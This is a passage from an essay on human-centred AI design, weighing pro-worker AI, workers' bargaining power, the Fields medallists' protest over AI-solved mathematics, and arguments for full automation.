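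People are also free to delegate decisions, and few patients want to work out their own dose of antibiotics. A doctor who decides without asking the patient gives her no more autonomy than a machine would. Autonomy is therefore a reason to give patients a say in the aims of treatment and a way to refuse it, but not necessarily a reason to have a professional check the machine.

Fixing the failings can make a system worse for the people it affects. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, describe how the call-centre company Teleperformance used AI to watch employees in their homes in Colombia. The software logged people as idle if they did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sent managers screenshots of apparent infractions such as eating at the desk. A more robust version would catch more infractions, a fairer one would treat all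 employees equally, and an interpretable one would show employees what had been counted against them. None of these improvements would address an employee's objection to being watched at home.

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare two apps that they guess are technically similar. Empowerment Companion gives cleaners advice, such as how to remove a grease stain, and is meant to build their independence. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They do not know which approach employers will eventually find more profitable, and warn that an employer could use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

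### Mathematics after the machines succeed

People need skill partly to take over when a machine fails. A machine that never failed would remove that reason, but understanding might still be worth having for its own sake. Mathematics is a good test of this, because a proof that software has certified stays correct.

In September 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) writes in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that this should have been one of the most exciting weeks in mathematics. Instead, on 11 September, Terence Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, published a protest called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

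The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but objected that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the work over many years, until ideally a student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. If AI produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, a solution no longer shows that anybody understands more, and mathematicians may stop passing ideas on.

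This resembles the fault in the hospital software that predicted cost instead of need. A proxy can work well until people pursue it for its own sake, and pursuing it more efficiently does not help. The medallists also complained about rushed announcements and poor credit for earlier work, which AI companies could address by waiting longer and citing more carefully. The complaint about understanding would remain even if every proof were correct and properly credited. However, Tao and the other signatories did not call for a halt and think AI could speed up genuine mathematical study.

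Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, supports part of their argument from experience. At about 11, this future Fields medallist tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that two cubes cannot add up to a third, and likewise for every higher power. He wrote out the differences between successive cubes, looking for a reason why none of them was itself a cube:

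| Step | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Differences of those | 12, 18, 24 |
| Differences again | 6, 6 |

He noticed that the sequence always ends in a constant. For cubes it is 6, or 3 × 2 × 1, and for nth powers it is n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. He had not proved the theorem, but finding the pattern himself helped him understand the subject much better when he later studied it at school. A pupil who had asked a machine for the proof would have missed this.

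Gowers still did not sign. He thinks mathematicians range from those who solve problems to understand to those who seek understanding to solve problems, and he did not want to tell the second group, which includes himself, that their temperament was wrong. Peter Scholze, who did sign, takes a firmer view. Universiteit Leiden (2026) reports that he had praised an earlier declaration on AI by saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. AI's success has also set back Gowers' own research. His group at Cambridge studied how people prove interesting theorems in order to make computers do the same, but language models then learned to prove them without any such insight. He still considers the human method worth studying.

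Two other replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took great ingenuity but can now be done with a satellite receiver. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what universities asked for.

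Doğan's criticism is fair, but it gives universities a reason to change what they reward and does not show that understanding is unimportant. Nguyen's comparison with longitude works only where people want the answer itself. Sailors wanted to know their position, and a receiver gives it to them. Someone who wants to know why a theorem is true still does not know after a machine certifies that it is. AI may also become good at explaining its proofs, which would address much of the medallists' complaint if people still made the effort to learn.

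The value of understanding therefore varies with the purpose of the work. A pupil writes an essay to learn, so a machine-written essay defeats the purpose, which is why Guest classed it as displacement. A patient mainly wants to recover, and the doctor's understanding is mostly a means to that. Tao and colleagues add that years of training teach people to ask new questions, in medicine as much as in mathematics. That is a reason for a society to keep some people who understand medicine deeply, but not for every patient to have a doctor check the machine.

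### What happens to workers' bargaining power

Greater capability strengthens another argument for human-centred design. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that people remain indispensable when machines let them do new things, so they can insist on a share of what they help to produce. If machines instead imitate what people already do, the machines' owners can replace those people, who then lose economic and political bargaining power. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely, but people no longer needed for production would be in a weak position if those who controlled the technology decided to share less.

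An invented example shows how this can happen even if nobody loses a job. A technician's repairs bring a firm $200 an hour, and the technician could earn $40 elsewhere. If they split the $160 gain evenly, the wage is $120. Then a new machine can do the same repairs for $60 an hour. The firm will now pay at most $60, and the technician will accept no less than $40, so an even split gives a wage of $50, less than half the earlier wage, even though the technician works as well as before.

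Brynjolfsson argues that workers' power comes partly from what they know. A company cannot own what is in an employee's head, so when knowledge is spread among many people, power is too. Once the company digitizes that knowledge, it can own and transfer it, and power can become more concentrated.

He also argues that imitating people creates less wealth than extending their abilities. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no modern medicine. This argument is weaker now than in 2022, because it assumes that machines take over existing tasks while people invent new ones, and AI has since solved mathematical problems that nobody had been able to solve. The argument about bargaining power does not need that assumption.

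Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, objects that the line between automation and augmentation is vague. Brynjolfsson praises Amazon for reinventing the bookshop instead of replacing cashiers with robots, but Gonçalves asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. A nineteenth-century knitting frame augmented the person who operated it and put several other textile workers out of work. Gonçalves would rather ask who controls the technology and why its owners keep so much of the wealth. He also asks why people object to automating office work when they often accept automating manual work.

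These are good objections to using "augmentation" as a label of approval. The argument about bargaining power still holds, since the knitting frame illustrates it rather well. But the objections suggest that design alone cannot solve the problem, because a tool that strengthens one worker's position may weaken another's.

### Pro-worker AI and its critics

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson try to draw the distinction more precisely. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types and take most of their examples from electrical work.

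| Type of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Helps workers do the same tasks | Electric cable stripper | Uncertain |
| Improves existing machines | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain |
| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks | Rises |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |

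Better tools have an uncertain effect on workers, because workers who produce more may drive down the price of what they sell. Only technologies that create new tasks count as clearly pro-worker. Such technologies matter a good deal, since more than six in ten workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

Part of the economists' case for collaboration depends on AI's failings. They argue that an automated system has to be nearly flawless to be useful, whereas a tool for experts, such as a stethoscope, does not. That argument would not apply to the ideal hospital system, though their account of why firms automate too much still would.

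In the repair example, suppose a contract keeps the technician's wage at $120 an hour. The firm saves $60 an hour by switching to the machine, while the technician takes the $40 job and loses $80 an hour. Together they are $20 an hour worse off, because the machine costs more than the technician's time is worth elsewhere, but the firm still has good reason to buy it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. They also blame AI companies' existing business models and a belief among computer scientists that the highest goal is to build machines that are better than people at everything.

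It is harder to establish how much this distorts the development of AI. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotal evidence. The abstract of the Brookings edition states that market failures lead to too little investment in pro-worker AI, while the abstract of another version, NBER working paper 34854, states only that they "may" do so.

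Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, criticises the definition of pro-worker AI. Expertise is expensive partly because it is scarce, so a technology that spreads a skill widely may make it less valuable. Literate people lost an advantage when everyone learned to read, yet nobody concludes that universal education was bad for workers. Gans is right that a high price for expertise is a poor goal in itself, because patients and customers pay it. But he agrees that it is somewhat better for technology to raise labour's share of income than to lower it, so this part of the economists' concern survives his criticism.

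Unger and Narayanan both think AI can develop in several directions besides full automation. They think too much research aims at automation, partly because of economic incentives and the culture of computer science. They do not oppose all automation, and accept that people sometimes resist it out of narrow self-interest at the expense of wider progress. They want to change AI's direction from the bottom up, through the market, with products such as white-box agents. They report that a small but growing number of businesses are moving towards collaboration after automation disappointed them. This shift is encouraging for them while AI is unreliable, but businesses would have less reason to make it if automation worked perfectly.

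The loss of bargaining power could extend beyond the workplace. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reliably only because they needed people to take part. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits, for instance, would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered. This could happen even if no AI system malfunctioned or resisted human control.

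This prediction may be too pessimistic. Pensioners have little bargaining power as workers, but many democracies treat them well because they vote. Norway earns a lot from oil and still provides generously for its people. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and pensioners live among taxpayers who expect to grow old themselves. These examples suggest that countries should settle how to share the gains while most people still have bargaining power.

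### The case for automating everything

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that nobody can really choose between assisting workers and replacing them. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They first argue from the history of invention that societies discover technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The Spanish and the Aztecs both had irrigation, currency and cities laid out in grids after more than 10,000 years of separate development.

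Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have held back some inventions, including nuclear power, but nuclear power has substitutes such as coal and gas. Countries kept building nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, despite efforts to stop their spread. They put AI in the same class as nuclear weapons because any country that rejected it would fall far behind. They also expect machines that replace workers to outcompete machines that assist them. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Because they think full automation is coming anyway, they want it sooner, for the material abundance and the medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives.

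The cleaning example is a serious challenge to human-centred design. If a task has to wait for a person, the number of people available limits how much of it gets done, and the delay harms those who go without. A policy that slowed automation to protect jobs could also slow the development of a cure.

The historical argument proves less, because simultaneous invention shows that a device tends to appear once it is possible, but not how people will use it or who will profit. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that human cloning is an awkward case, but reply that it offers no quick advantage. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Luke Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that humanity coordinates badly now but could learn to do it better.

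The claim that the outcome would be good has even less support. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by a self-described technological determinist, points out that Mechanize argues for inevitability at length but covers the benefits in a paragraph and a half, without evidence. Barnett and colleagues also do not explain how the abundance would reach people who no longer earned wages. Their forecast makes Brynjolfsson's concern more pressing, because the fewer workers an economy needs, the more everyone else depends on the owners.

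### Whose needs, and at whose expense?

"Human-centred" does not specify which humans, and ISO's six principles do not settle whose needs come first when they conflict. Acemoglu and colleagues use three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance to show how easily such conflicts arise.

- The Automator directs untrained people through repairs. Airlines save money, and trained mechanics earn less.
- The Assistant helps mechanics to diagnose faults and learn faster. Beginners gain, but experienced mechanics may face more competition.
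- Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to work on spacecraft. Almost nobody does this work yet, so no existing workers lose.

A designer who consulted only experienced mechanics might reject the Assistant, even though beginners and airlines would want it. Even the Automator would give work to people who could not afford the training. The economists' policies raise similar conflicts. One policy is looser occupational licensing, and Gans doubts that doctors would consider it pro-worker.

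Automation can also help workers who are at a disadvantage. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a Chinese delivery platform that added software to convert speech to text and text to speech, so that couriers with impaired hearing could phone customers. These couriers had received worse reviews than other couriers with similar experience. With the software, they caught up and then did better than their hearing colleagues.

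Consulting everyone can reveal such conflicts, but somebody still has to resolve them, and the purpose of the work is a sensible guide. A hospital exists to treat the sick, so its patients' health should normally count for more than its staff's wish to keep a task, though the staff still have a claim to fair pay and help with retraining. Workers have a much stronger claim when a system mainly affects them, as monitoring them at home does. In practice the owner usually decides, which is why bargaining power matters for design as well as wages.

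Human-centred design is hardest to defend to someone whom the machine alone would have served better. Suppose the ideal system, working alone, chooses the right treatment for 96 patients in 100, and a doctor who can overrule it gets 93 right. Keeping the doctor in charge means that three more patients in every 100 get the wrong treatment. The hospital can hardly tell those patients that somebody had to be accountable, because it could have taken responsibility itself. Nor can it tell them that the doctor needed the income, because it could have paid the doctor to do something else. Respect for autonomy justifies the doctor's role only to patients who asked for a doctor's judgement.

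Preserving skill is a better reason. Teaching hospitals let junior doctors treat patients who might do slightly better with a senior one, because future patients will need experienced doctors. But senior doctors supervise the juniors, and a patient can usually object. The comparison also assumes future patients will need the skill, which is doubtful if the machine is reliable. At the very least, the hospital owes patients the figures and the option of treatment by the machine alone.

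If nearly everyone took that option, few doctors would get enough practice to stay good at the work, and patients who wanted a human decision could lose that choice. A public health service could pay to keep some doctors in practice, as it pays for other services that few people use, but most patients would then be paying through their taxes for something they had turned down.
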